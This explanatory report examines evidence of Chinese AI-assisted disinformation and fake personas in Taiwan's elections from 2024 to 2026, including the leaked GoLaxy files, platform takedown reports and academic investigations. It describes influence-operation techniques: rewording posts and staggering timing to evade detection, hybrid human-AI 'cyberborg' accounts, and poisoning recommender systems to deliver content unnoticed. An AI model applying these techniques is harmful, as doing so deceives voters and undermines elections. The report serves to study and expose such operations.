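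The most specific technical evidence concerns a less famous video, which a YouTube account called TrueTJL posted on 22 December 2023. It claimed that Lai had once been an informant for the Investigation Bureau. The bureau said the video was AI-generated or a deepfake and traced it to an internet address in mainland China, according to news reports quoted on Cofacts, a crowd-sourced fact-checking site. The address may not show where the video came from, since people can route their traffic through another country. The bureau was also defending its own reputation, because the video implicated two of its former officers. Still, investigators did not produce even an address for the Ko recording.

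A forged paternity test got much more attention than any of these. An anonymous user of a hacking forum posted it six days before the vote as proof that Lai had a secret child. ASPI counted nearly 20,000 mentions by fake accounts, more than 13,000 of them on the eve of the election. ASPI thought the accounts probably belonged to a second China-based network that usually posed as Indians and posted about Indian politics.

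AI was incidental to the rumour about a secret child, a last-minute release that probably came from China. Hung and colleagues include the rumour in their list of AI fakes, and some short videos repeated it with AI-generated voices. But forging a laboratory report does not require AI, and ASPI did not suggest that anyone had used it.

### What Doublethink Lab found

Doublethink Lab and its partners monitored social media every day from 1 October 2023 to 31 January 2024. They covered Taiwanese forums such as PTT and Dcard, Facebook and Instagram, and the Chinese platforms Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Ferenczy and Lau list the four things they looked for:

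- false information about the election or current events;
- storylines that matched Beijing's propaganda against Taiwan;
- data suggesting that Chinese or China-affiliated actors had helped to spread a message;
- fake accounts acting in concert.

The analysts then tried to work out whether the material came from abroad and whether the people spreading it had ties to Chinese organisations.

According to Radio Free Asia's summary of the research, researchers found that operators used generative AI for large-scale spam and to vary what fake accounts posted and when. This may matter more than forged voices because investigators often catch fake accounts when many of them publish the same words at the same hour, and software that rewords each post and staggers the timing removes that clue.

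Ferenczy and Lau's main figures for AI are for the "Secret History", and they don't estimate what share of the suspicious material involved AI. The study also can't show what share of all false information was Chinese, because its analysts were looking for signs of Chinese involvement. Their second criterion could also pick up Taiwanese people who agreed with Beijing. Jerry Yu, a senior analyst at the lab, acknowledged after the vote that it was hard to tell manipulation from real public opinion, according to Taiwan News.

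Some of the Chinese activity in the study seems to have been done without AI. In the autumn of 2023, when Taiwan was discussing a labour agreement with India, a rumour spread that 100,000 Indian workers would arrive at once. Fake accounts posing as Taiwanese users spread it too, but they wrote in simplified characters instead of the traditional ones used in Taiwan, a mistake that a language model could easily have corrected. However, Microsoft found the same mistake in AI-made images that accused Lai of embezzlement.

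Other observers also thought AI played a small part. Li wrote in December 2023 that deepfakes were "relatively few" and that most false videos and pictures were old material, crudely edited or given a misleading caption. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, concluded that AI content played "a minority role" in the campaign's disinformation. The *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) attributes 1.87% of social media activity in the week to 6 January to troll accounts. That figure covers all trolling, with or without AI, so the share made with AI could have been smaller.

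After the vote, the most prominent false claims were about fraud. In one widely shared video, an election worker recorded a vote for the wrong candidate. The editor had left out the part where voters noticed the error and officials corrected it. According to the Taipei Times, Ko's supporters spread such videos on TikTok, and the original source of the videos is unclear.

### The recall votes of 2025

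Taiwanese voters can remove a legislator mid-term. In 2025 campaigners tried to remove KMT legislators, who had joined the TPP in blocking Lai's policies and cutting his government's budget. The votes took place on 26 July and 23 August. All 24 legislators in the July round kept their seats.

Beijing strongly opposed the recalls, so this was a likely moment for it to intervene. Doublethink Lab identified 51 China-linked accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites. Lin reports that together they published 91 posts with the same slogan, "I am Taiwanese, and I oppose pan-green" (the DPP's side). That is a small number for a campaign that involved millions of voters. Lin does not say that the operators used AI, and the repetition suggests that they didn't, since a chatbot could easily have varied the wording.

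The Taiwan FactCheck Center studied false claims from mid-June to late July, which leaves out most of the run-up to the August vote. Most concerned voting procedure, such as rumours about invisible ink and tampered ballot boxes, and some had circulated in earlier elections. Li (2025), in *An Analysis of False Information Surrounding the Taiwanese “Great Recall” Vote*, judged that the claims seemed to come from within Taiwan and were aimed at both sides. Worried citizens started many of them, and politicians and journalists passed some on.

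Li saw few signs of AI. Two popular fake videos showed Tsai urging people to vote and Han Kuo-yu, the KMT speaker of the legislature, urging them not to. Both needed only ordinary editing of old campaign footage. Li cautions that the analysis covered only false claims. It would have missed any AI-generated propaganda that used accurate facts.

The Taiwan Information Environment Research Center (IORG), another research group, saw more of Beijing's influence. It found that warnings that war would follow if the recalls succeeded were common, and said that the Communist Party and its supporters often played on fears about war and the cost of living, according to the Taipei Times (2025). But many Taiwanese people with no link to Beijing also fear a war. Li found that false claims rarely mentioned war. The two findings probably differ because fact-checkers cannot mark a prediction of war true or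 false, as they can a rumour about ballot boxes.

During the KMT's own leadership contest later in 2025, candidate Hau Lung-bin complained that overseas accounts were trying to influence the result, and his ally Jaw Shaw-kong blamed China outright. ChinaTalk's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election* calls this a turning point, because KMT politicians had previously disputed such claims. Hau cited a National Security Bureau count of more than 1,000 videos on the Chinese version of TikTok and more than 20 YouTube accounts, at least half of which posted from outside Taiwan. ChinaTalk adds that AI propaganda was used much less to pass off invented events as real than for other purposes.

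### How much was AI, and how much was Chinese?

The evidence doesn't show what percentage of cases involved AI or came from China, but few clearly did both. The "Secret History" videos are the best example, followed by the AI-made images of Lai and probably the video about his supposed past as an informant. The Gou recording also belongs in this group if Microsoft was right about the voice. There is evidence linking the forged paternity test and the 51 accounts to China, but little sign that they involved AI. The Ko recording appears to be AI-made, but nothing ties it to a particular country. Most of the rumours that fact-checkers dealt with in 2025 neither involved AI nor came from China.

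This record supports two of the DPP's three warnings more strongly than the third. Chinese networks had used fake accounts many times, and had released damaging material just before a vote at least twice. The record contains almost no evidence of "precision delivery". The "Secret History" campaign promoted one book to everyone, and the Taiwan FactCheck Center found fake accounts posting the same rumour in groups with opposing politics.

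## Do Chinese operators have AI systems that profile voters and tailor messages to them?

Chinese companies have built much of what such a system would need, and one of them claimed to hold records on nearly everyone in Taiwan. But nobody has publicly documented a Chinese operator using data to pick out a group of Taiwanese voters and then sending that group its own message, both of which the DPP's "precision delivery" requires. The best evidence comes from the operators' side, mostly from a single leak.

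### The GoLaxy leak

GoLaxy (Zhongke Tianji in Chinese) is a Beijing company that sells software for monitoring public opinion. A research institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of the company's internal files. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein first thought they were spam, but he pasted passages into a language model and saw that they were about persuasion. He showed them to Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt, who was initially "very skeptical".

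The leaker seems to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The files include speeches to officials, software designs, sales targets and research proposals. Most are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Goldstein and Benson described the files in an August 2025 essay for the Times, which also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They then published the files in *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others could check them.

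GoLaxy told the Times that the information was false. It denied having a bot network or psychological profiling tools, denied doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, and said it was an independent business with no government ties. These denials are hard to reconcile with the files, in which staff boast of both bots and profiles. After the Times asked for comment, the company removed references to its national-security work from its website. Former US officials said that American spy agencies had information confirming its work for Chinese intelligence.

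Doublethink Lab, which analysed the Taiwan material, identified four social media accounts that it was confident GoLaxy ran. Engineers named and pictured in the files had followed or befriended two of them, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

The files are therefore probably genuine, but some of their claims may be untrue. The people who wrote them were often seeking money or favour, and people doing so tend to describe what they hope to build as if it already worked.

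### From collecting posts to measuring the response

GoLaxy's main product was the "Smart Propaganda System", which it called GoPro. A speech that GoLaxy's team prepared for leaders of the Academy, apparently in 2020, describes it as a sequence of steps.

The software first collects posts and news. The team claimed eight million sources covering Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States, India and other places. The material included four million posts from X (formerly Twitter) but only 10,000 from Facebook, according to the Times. That mix is poorly suited to Taiwan, where few people use X and a great many use Facebook.

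The software also profiles people. One of the files sets a goal of profiling 200,000 of Hong Kong's roughly 750,000 Twitter users by gender, age, occupation, location and education. In the design for a related tool, an operator enters keywords, dates, a platform and a region, and gets a group of accounts with something in common. The profile categories are close to those in the DPP's warning, which described messages tailored to a voter's age, occupation, region or political leaning. But the designers planned to break down what people talked about only for media and "key" accounts, not ordinary ones. That is more useful for finding influential critics than for sorting voters.

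GoPro's writing tools could continue a sentence, suggest source material, or reword one draft into several versions with the same meaning. The company also designed fake personas, each with a nationality, language, time zone, hobbies, social role and political leaning, and software that chose online behaviour to match. The team said it had built up "several hundred" humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, and could make them post, comment and share in bulk from one control panel.

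Rules from November 2020 covered the timing of the bots' activity but included nothing about matching messages to readers. Several bots could post the same message at once, but no bot could repeat a message within four hours. Likes and follows had to be hours apart, partly because the team had too few internet addresses.

A research proposal in the files comes closer to precision delivery. It concerns recommender systems, the software that decides what a platform shows each user. Many of these systems find people with similar habits and show each person what the others liked. An attacker can create fake accounts that imitate the intended audience's habits and then favour a particular item, so that the platform recommends it to the real people they resemble. The proposal was to find such weaknesses and use them to deliver content to chosen users without the users or the platform noticing.

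The last step is to measure the response. Another proposal describes a "closed loop" in which the operators assess the situation, find targets and their psychological weak points, steer opinion, and evaluate the effect. This closely resembles the "industry chain" in the DPP's post, where operators learn from each round what persuades people, but the proposal describes a system that its authors wanted to develop. In the speeches to officials, the team claimed to have dealt with evaluation and feedback but cited no measurement of anyone changing their mind.

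Goldstein and Benson make a stronger claim in their essay, writing that GoLaxy customises content to a person's values, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and that its personas can hold what looks like a conversation and adapt as it goes on. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Goldstein says the ability to tailor messages to the individual is new. But he and Benson concede in the essay that the documents contain no examples of these conversations. Without a message and the profile behind it, nobody can check how well the tailoring worked, or whether it went beyond choosing a topic.

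### What GoLaxy had on Taiwan

Taipei Times and The Online Citizen accounts of Doublethink Lab's analysis show that the company had collected a lot of data about Taiwan, but that some of its intended uses for the data were still only plans.

| Material | Contents | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Household registration | About 23 million records from closed sources | Collected, by the company's account |
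| Politicians | 170 files covering career, home, education and religion | Collected |
| Organisations | 75 parties, 13,000 religious groups, nearly 24,000 civic associations | Collected |
| Social media accounts | About 5,000 "key" accounts | Identified as targets |
| People in the news | Four lists (hardliner, friendly, swing, objective) of at least 1,000 each | A project; completion unclear |
| Virtual characters | At least 100, speaking Mandarin, Hoklo (Taiwanese) and English | Planned, according to The Online Citizen; created, according to the Taipei Times |

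The household records are the most alarming item because Taiwan has only about 23 million people. Such a register normally gives a date of birth and an address, which would cover age and region, two of the DPP's four criteria. It doesn't show how someone votes or which Facebook or Threads account is theirs. An operator has to match a person to an account before sending them a tailored message. GoLaxy described matching its database to online sources, but its list of key accounts has about 5,000 entries, or one for every 4,600 people in Taiwan.

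Most of the other material concerns politicians, organisations and people in the news. A client could ask which DPP politicians were organising protests against China in a particular place, or which KMT politicians held important positions. The "swing" list was to consist of people journalists had written about, although its name suggests an election campaign. This material would be useful for recruiting, pressuring or discrediting prominent people, but of little use for reaching ordinary undecided voters.

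The clearest evidence of work on a Taiwanese election is a weekly report dated 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential vote. GoLaxy counted 94,791 posts and articles in a week, plus about 539,000 reactions such as likes, comments and shares. It sorted them by the three main parties and estimated how the public felt about particular issues. For example, it found that only 6% of reactions were positive when the KMT's candidate, Hou Yu-ih, proposed letting Chinese students work in Taiwan.

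The report ends with advice to an unnamed client on "our side". One recommendation was to mobilise a "net army" against the DPP's claim that the KMT was selling out Taiwan. This is direct evidence that a Chinese company advised covert online action on the KMT's behalf during a Taiwanese campaign. But the advice doesn't single out any age group, district or occupation, and the files don't show whether anyone followed it.

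In December 2025 the Taipei Times, citing Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun, reported that the files also pointed to propaganda aimed at Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential race. Most of the dated files are from 2023 or earlier, so any plan in them for 2026 would have been an early one.

### Built, sold or used?

GoLaxy's staff were fairly modest about their progress. In the longer speech to the Academy's leaders, the team said it had taken only the first step of a "long march" and that its system fell short of what the state needed. It had begun without a national project or state funding. Under a plan for 2021, the team had until the end of that year to settle the system's basic form and until 2023 to find its main users.

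A shorter version of the speech goes further, claiming that the Ministry of State Security, military intelligence, front-line military units and the office for Hong Kong affairs had used "some" of the technology, including on Taiwan Strait issues. The Online Citizen reports that a client list in the files also names Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office and the 311 Base, a military unit that runs psychological operations against Taiwan. These would be the obvious customers for a system aimed at Taiwanese voters, but GoLaxy also sold monitoring and analysis, and a name on a client list doesn't show which product the client bought.

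Hong Kong is the best-documented example of targeting. The team said it had searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts for people involved in the debate over the 2020 national security law, and picked out more than 3,000 main participants and more than 100 opinion leaders. According to Goldstein and Benson, GoLaxy then used fake profiles to "correct" them. If that is accurate, the company profiled users to choose whom to answer. But it chose them based on what they had publicly said about one law, which takes far less data than predicting what will persuade a stranger.

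Specialists disagree about how much further GoLaxy got. Goldstein and Benson called AI propaganda "operational" and wrote that the company had already deployed its technology in Taiwan, while Vanderbilt's own announcement called it "apparently deployed". The Times' reporters, who read the same files, found it unclear whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and send targeted propaganda automatically. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told them the question was whether the Chinese "can actually do the things they say they can".

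Ohlberg (2026) takes a more cautious view in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank. She reports that the fake accounts researchers had found in the files were at an early stage, that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing, and that most products relied on human operators. GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating personas on Facebook. It gave each persona its own device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, which made the accounts harder to detect but also more expensive to multiply. Her assessment fits the files better than the essay's does, because it explains why the company kept asking for support.

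The files are also old for AI. GoLaxy's team pitched its writing tools two years before ChatGPT appeared, and by 2025 the company's public platform had begun using DeepSeek, a much more capable Chinese model. An operator in 2026 could ask any good chatbot to rewrite one complaint about the DPP for pensioners, students and pineapple farmers, and get all three versions in seconds. The hard parts now are probably getting accurate data on voters, keeping fake accounts from being removed and putting each version in front of the right people, and better language models help less with those.

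### Is there an industry chain?

The evidence for an organised industry is stronger than the evidence for tailored messages. The DPP's post gave no basis for its "industry chain", but Ohlberg identified one from company websites, procurement records and the leaked files. In 2016 Beijing made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbursts of public anger online. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices began buying monitoring services, and a large, competitive market grew to supply them.

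Many of the vendors also sell tools for steering discussions. One product, called "Army Dog", lets a manager assign tasks to paid or volunteer commenters, give them talking points, coordinate when and where they post, and track what they do. Firms also specialise and work together. GoLaxy lists another company as its partner for creating virtual personas. TRS, a larger competitor, advertises election forecasting. Chinese businesses therefore cover most of the steps that the DPP named, from collecting data to measuring results.

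These companies mainly serve officials who worry about opinion inside China, though some now follow foreign platforms too. Ohlberg expects generative AI to help them most where they lack staff who know foreign languages. It helps less with this against Taiwan, where most people read and speak Mandarin, although a model can still supply Taiwanese vocabulary and the traditional characters that operators have often got wrong. The DPP also alleged that collaborators in Taiwan pass the messages on, and the GoLaxy evidence reveals little about them.

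### What AI companies saw

AI companies can see what operators ask their models to do, which outside researchers can't. In June 2025 OpenAI said Chinese propagandists had used its chatbot, ChatGPT, to write social media posts and comments and to draft performance reviews of that work for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI said another Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write marketing material about its own services. The only Taiwanese subject was a game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party. The operators wrote comments criticising the game, which was a political target but had no connection with an election or a particular group of voters.

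*China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) cites two OpenAI reports from 2026 in which operators linked to China used language models for strategy as well as for writing. The February report covers a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the June report covers US policy debates.

The February report has the more direct evidence of profiling. A user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help with a status report that mentioned 300 operators in one province. OpenAI found that people in the wider effort also ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, for tasks that included monitoring and profiling. The targets were adversaries of the Chinese state at home and abroad, such as Takaichi, not segments of an electorate.

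That case also shows the limits of such reports, because OpenAI can read what users type into ChatGPT and ban them, but it cannot see how they use models that run on other computers. A careful operator would keep its most sensitive work and data, including a stolen population register, away from an American company.

In the 2026 case that most clearly involves Taiwan, Meta reported in March that it had removed a network that originated in China and targeted people in Taiwan. Jao writes that the network used Taiwanese internet addresses to look local, promoted pro-Beijing messages and criticised the DPP on several Facebook pages. It also spent about $15,000 on advertising. Paid advertising is the easiest way to reach a chosen group because the platform lets customers select an audience by age or place. It isn't known whether this network used those options, and it seems to have relied more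 on people than on AI.

### An instruction left in a post

A Chinese content farm accidentally published a line from an instruction to an AI, giving researchers an unusually direct look at AI-assisted work aimed at Taiwan. A team led by political scientist Austin Wang found the line while studying the farm's posts. It called for a version of the article for Taiwanese readers, in traditional Chinese, historically accurate and no longer than 500 words. Jao reports that somebody deleted the line within two minutes of publication, but it survived in the post's public editing history. News of the discovery came out in February 2026.

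The instruction is good evidence that the content farm used AI to adapt material for Taiwan, because the operator named Taiwan in it. Traditional characters alone would not have identified the audience, since people in Hong Kong and Macau read them too. The quick correction suggests that someone was checking the posts, or at least looked at this one after it went up.

But the intended audience was "Taiwanese readers" in general. The operator didn't ask for a version for young women in Kaohsiung or retired soldiers, and supplied no data about the readers. A newspaper might give a translator a similar instruction. The request for historical accuracy also suggests that the article was about the past, and not necessarily false. The line doesn't show who was paying for the work. The team could see it only because somebody had slipped up, so one such post can't show how many others came from the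 same process.

### Nobody found tailored messages in 2026

The Vanderbilt researchers who had publicised the GoLaxy files worked with Doublethink Lab to look for this kind of messaging in Taiwan in October and November 2026. They examined suspicious accounts and found fake ones that used AI, but no evidence of the highly targeted messages that GoLaxy had been exploring, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article.

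This result deserves some weight because Goldstein and Benson had argued more forcefully than almost anyone that such messaging was already in use, so they had a reason to find it. They also had a tool for spotting machine-written text and a Taiwanese partner that knew the files. The activity researchers did find looked more like broadcasting than tailored messaging. Posts from 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts drew more than 25 million views, according to Doublethink Lab's findings in CNA.

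The result also undercuts the OECD monitor's summary, which lists "precision-targeted misinformation campaigns" among the tactics already in use in 2026. Billion Lee, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Cofacts, told Defense One (2024) that China could use big data to target specific individuals with disinformation. She may be right about the ability, but she gave no documented case of its use.

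Even if tailored messages were common, though, outside researchers would have trouble identifying them. A researcher who finds a post about hospital waiting times can read it and look up the account, but can't see whether the operator wrote it for people over 65 in Chiayi or whether those people were the ones who saw it. Even if mostly older people saw it, that wouldn't prove the operator had targeted them, because the platform's algorithm also shows different posts to different users.

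A tailored campaign would also give each group different text, so investigators couldn't identify it by looking for repeated wording. Vanderbilt's tool compares language patterns, tone and word choice to help establish whether a person or a machine wrote a message, but it can't show why a particular person received it.

The most personal messages would probably travel through LINE chats or direct messages. A voter who got one would have no reason to think that the neighbours had received something different. Platforms can see more than any one voter, but many have cut back the teams that look for manipulation, a problem that Benson and the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta discussed for Lawfare.

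So the failure to find tailored messages is fairly good evidence against a large campaign of them on public platforms such as Threads, but weak evidence against one in private chats. The difficulty of detecting such messages doesn't support the DPP's allegation, because investigators would also find nothing if there were no operation. Operators also had a plain reason not to tailor messages, since paying to match a household register to individual accounts may not be worth the trouble if a simple complaint about the government can reach a huge audience on Threads.

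Stronger evidence would have to connect a message to the data used to tailor it. Investigators might get that from a platform's advertising records, from an operator's list of which groups should receive which version, or from many volunteers who let researchers compare the messages they received.

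## Did fake Taiwanese accounts campaign before the 2026 vote?

Fake accounts posing as Taiwanese people attacked the DPP before the vote, and some used AI. However, the accounts that investigators most clearly showed to be fake mostly did not campaign. The group that drew the most attention was nearly 2,700 Threads accounts, which Meta said had posted nothing about the election.

An account fits the DPP's August warning about "identity disguise" only if it is fake, uses AI and takes some part in politics. Most investigations established only one or two of these.

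### Facebook pages from China

In the last quarter of 2025, Meta removed a network from China of 154 Facebook accounts, 23 Facebook pages and one Instagram account, which it reported in March 2026. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) names two of the pages, Taiwan Gossip Net and New Generation Rebellion. The operators wrote in traditional characters and claimed that Taiwanese volunteers ran the pages. About 93,000 accounts followed at least one page.

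The operators used proxies to route their traffic through computers in Taiwan, so that they appeared to be there. They paid for about $15,000 of advertising in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. Meta thought the aim was probably to look more legitimate. But yuan seems an odd choice for people pretending to be Taiwanese volunteers, so they may just have used whatever bank cards they had.

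The pages and their websites invited visitors to send in anonymous complaints about public life in Taiwan. This was an easy way to sound local, because real Taiwanese people could supply the grievances in their own words.

Meta did not mention AI when it described the Taiwan network. The same report describes in detail how a network run by the Pakistani military used AI to write posts, invent journalists and put them in videos, so Meta was looking for AI and would probably have reported it here too. That supports Jao's view that people ran the Taiwan network by hand, but Meta could easily miss text that an operator had pasted into Facebook from a chatbot.

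The network Meta removed is the best-documented case of impersonation, because Meta can see logins and payments that outside researchers can't. But Meta removed it at least eleven months before the vote, so it is evidence of what Chinese operators were doing in 2025.

Meta's next report, the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), came out in August 2026 and mainly covers the first half of the year. It describes covert networks from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, but none from China. Meta tries to report every such network it removes, so it probably did not remove another one aimed at Taiwan in those months. Every network in the report used generative AI in some way, if only for profile pictures, whereas the 2025 pages were run by hand.

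### Dating profiles and stale emergency alerts

NewsGuard later found 294 suspicious dating profiles on Threads. According to Lin, the network started in May 2026. Seventy of the accounts posted identical dating profiles, and NewsGuard found 90 occasions when several accounts posted similar content at once. Some photos belonged to real influencers in China and Taiwan, and others were AI-generated.

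The operators also made mistakes about Taiwan. One account described the rice noodles of Hsinchu, a city in the north-west, as "sour and sweet", but the dish is savoury.

The accounts were almost certainly fake, because seventy supposedly different women had the same profile. Their political purpose is less certain. NewsGuard's headline described the network as an attempt to influence the next election, but none of the accounts had posted anything political by 24 June.

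NewsGuard had two reasons to expect the accounts to post about politics later. They appeared about six months before the vote, when such networks usually start. Also, 118 of them had handles that combined an animal's name with six to eight digits, a pattern NewsGuard had seen in February on accounts attacking the DPP.

But a shared naming pattern might only mean that two customers bought accounts from the same supplier. The profiles would also suit an ordinary romance scam. Lin mentions a nonpolitical one that the research firm Graphika found in March, in which Chinese operators used AI-enhanced dating profiles to take money and personal data from older American men.

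Another warning in June concerned 163 Facebook pages. The DPP's China Affairs Department cited their emergency alerts and closure notices later that month. *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (Wen and Shih, 2026) reports the findings of an anonymous cybersecurity expert. The pages published 383 posts on 15 June, all of them old news. At one point 14 pages carried the same post simultaneously, and 34 posts appeared within five minutes. The expert concluded that a single scheduling system was working through a fixed list of pages. The pages' overseas administrators were in Hong Kong, Malaysia and China.

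The expert suspected a test run for the November elections. Old news about a school closure is unlikely to persuade anyone, but it lets an operator check how fast a network can publish. The motive could also be commercial, because pages funded by advertising recycle alarming headlines to get clicks. The expert noted that the pages sent visitors elsewhere, which would fit either purpose.

He thought the pages were probably tied to the Boundless Group (Wubianjie), a marketing firm in Hebei province. He said that in recent years the company had used AI to rewrite Chinese articles in Taiwanese-style traditional Chinese and had spread them through pages with no obvious politics. That describes the firm's general practice, and three stock headlines about alerts and closures would not have required AI.

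The Online Citizen's *Chinese marketing firm embedded pro-Beijing narratives in Taiwan lifestyle pages, RSF finds* (2026) describes an example of the method found by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group. A Facebook page called "50 Plus Healthy Life" offered wellness advice to older Taiwanese readers. In March 2026, just after American forces entered Israel's conflict with Iran, the page published a long post arguing that Tehran did not have to defeat Washington, only wear down its will. Somebody later deleted the post, but the investigators had kept a screenshot.

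Such a page also offers a simple alternative to the voter profiling that GoLaxy's engineers were working on. A health page that attracts followers over 50 lets its operator reach that age group without stolen data. But the post was about Iran, which has little to do with Taiwan's county elections.

### The accounts that officials reported to Meta

On 20 November, eight days before the vote, Reuters reported that Taiwanese officials had flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta. Almost all were less than four months old, according to the full report in AsiaOne.

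A government report sorted 2,400 of the accounts into 27 clusters. The accounts in each cluster had similar Chinese names followed by different numbers. About 74% of the 2,400 listed China as their location, 25% listed none and 1% listed Russia. Officials concluded that operators in China or Russia had created the accounts in bulk, probably to influence the local elections.

Meta agreed that the accounts were fake but disputed their importance. It removed them and said its own systems had already disabled many. It said they were "low-quality fake accounts", that none had posted about election-related topics, and that most had no followers.

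This is hard to reconcile with what security officials had told the Taiwanese press three days earlier. 張 reported their claim that more than 2,000 problem accounts from China and Russia had suddenly switched to long political posts on Threads. The accounts had previously posted about daily life, group-buying offers, fortune-telling or sport. Another official gave Reuters a similar description.

The officials and Meta could both be partly right. The officials may have generalised from a minority of the accounts. Meta may have defined "election-related" narrowly, so that a post attacking the president did not count. Or the accounts that switched to politics may not have been on the list Meta checked. Meta is better placed to know because it can see everything an account has published, including deleted posts, but it also has an interest in making the problem look small.

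The location data support Meta's version. About 1,780 of the 2,400 accounts listed China as their location, which would be foolish for anyone posing as a disappointed voter in Taichung. Most of them were probably stock that somebody had made in bulk and not yet used. Meta's August report describes the same practice in Pakistan, where somebody had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts. Most were dormant, and Meta thought the owners were letting them age before using them. If the Threads accounts were meant for this election, their operators had left themselves little time to build a following, although even an account without followers can like and repost what others write.

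The officials also told Meta about some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most of which attacked DPP politicians and policies. These accounts received far less attention than the 2,700 but fit the DPP's warning better, because they combined AI with politics. The link to China rests on the officials' judgement, and Taiwanese people who dislike the DPP could also make such videos.

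Large totals of fake accounts are generally a poor guide to campaigning. New Kerala (2026) reported that the National Security Bureau counted more than 45,000 fake accounts in 2025. That is about 17 times as many as officials reported to Meta before the election, but the count covers a whole year and every subject.

### What Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab found

The Vanderbilt University researchers and Doublethink Lab studied accounts that were posting in October and November 2026, so their work is better evidence of campaigning than a count of accounts that were only registered. The same study found no tailored messages.

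The suspicious accounts posted about food, animals and celebrities, and gradually mixed in support for China and unification, according to Webindia123. Some attacked the DPP directly, accusing it of corruption and poor government. The early posts also included sexualised images, according to *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026), a Portuguese translation of the New York Times report on the study.

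The researchers divided the fake activity into traditional, hybrid and AI-powered operations. In a traditional operation, people write the posts and run the accounts by hand. The researchers called some hybrid operations "cyberborgs" because these combined AI-generated images with posts written by human operators.

This division of labour makes sense because a person who knows Taiwan can write a convincing sentence about a typhoon holiday in a few seconds, but can't produce forty photographs of the same woman who doesn't exist. Operators used to steal photographs from real people, and anyone could find the originals with an image search, whereas an AI-generated face has no original to find.

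Cyberborgs are also hard for investigators to detect. Software that looks for machine-written text will miss them because a person writes their posts. Their timing looks human too, and the researchers found that some accounts posted during regular business hours. An AI-generated picture may help reveal a fake account but doesn't prove that it is fake, since many real people use one to avoid showing their face.

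Other accounts appeared to support the DPP while interacting with pro-China accounts in ways that helped spread Beijing's messages. Security officials told 張 that some accounts on Threads posed as DPP supporters, and that the network urged people not to vote and spread a rumour about unpaid online propagandists.

This disguise makes sense because DPP supporters on Threads may ignore a stranger who backs the KMT but listen to someone who claims to have voted for the DPP for years and lost faith in the party. The operator doesn't have to win them over to the KMT, because the DPP also loses a vote when a supporter stays home. One security official told Reuters that the accounts do not necessarily back particular candidates but make people "grow disgusted with democracy".

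These accounts are also the hardest to judge, because every governing party has real supporters who are fed up with it and say so in much the same words. Frequent interaction with pro-China users does not prove that an account is fake. A person on Threads may be arguing with those users, and each angry reply may help their posts spread. A careful investigator would look for signs that the same operator runs the supposed DPP supporter's account and the pro-China accounts, such as matching creation dates or repeated posts within seconds of each other.

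### From noodles to politics

The investigations describe different stages in the life of a fake persona. Together, they suggest the following sequence, although no single account is known to have gone through all of it.

A typical account opens in May, about six months before the vote. It has a handle like "bear" followed by seven digits, a young woman's face, and a profile that lists her location as Taiwan. Its early posts are about noodles or looking for a husband. NewsGuard thinks these posts are meant to build credibility, make connections and learn about the men who reply.

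Over the summer, the persona gains followers. The Vanderbilt team found accounts that had spent months posting provocative AI-generated images on Instagram before they turned to politics on Threads. Instagram suits pictures better than Threads does, and because Meta owns both, a user can carry an identity from one to the other. Taiwanese officials told Reuters that they had found no accounts on Instagram like the ones they flagged on Threads. The officials may have been looking at a different network, or at only the later part of the same process.

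The officials told 張 that some accounts posed as fortune-telling masters and published tarot predictions. People already expect a fortune-teller to talk about the future, so a follower who came for advice about love could get a forecast about the election without the account seeming to change the subject.

One official told Reuters that in the last weeks before the election, the persona criticises the government, attacks candidates, says she is disappointed with the ruling party, and announces that she won't vote.

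Brett Benson of Vanderbilt said the campaign showed considerable patience. In June, Jerry Yu of Doublethink Lab similarly told NewsGuard that such accounts appear apolitical at first and that operators use the audience later, when something important happens. AI makes the accounts less work to maintain in the meantime, since one person can keep many personas supplied with pictures and small talk.

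In its August report, Meta described a more advanced version, which it called "full-stack synthetic personas". A network from Russia gave its invented people matching AI-generated photos and videos, as well as biographies and research articles. Investigators have not reported anything as elaborate in the accounts aimed at Taiwan's election.

A change of subject is weak evidence on its own, however. Thousands of real people also spend most of the year posting about food and turn to politics in November because of the election. Researchers usually start with an account that is posting about politics and then read backwards, so six months of earlier food posts look like preparation. To know how suspicious the pattern is, they would have to check how often genuine users follow it too.

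### How to tell people from software

Vanderbilt's tool is of a general kind that uses language to test whether a person or a machine wrote a post. Such a test starts with two collections of text, one written by people and one by software. A program counts features in each, such as word frequency, sentence length, and the amount of slang or punctuation, and learns which combinations are more common in the machine-written collection. It can then score a new post, and researchers decide how high the score must be before they call the writer a machine.

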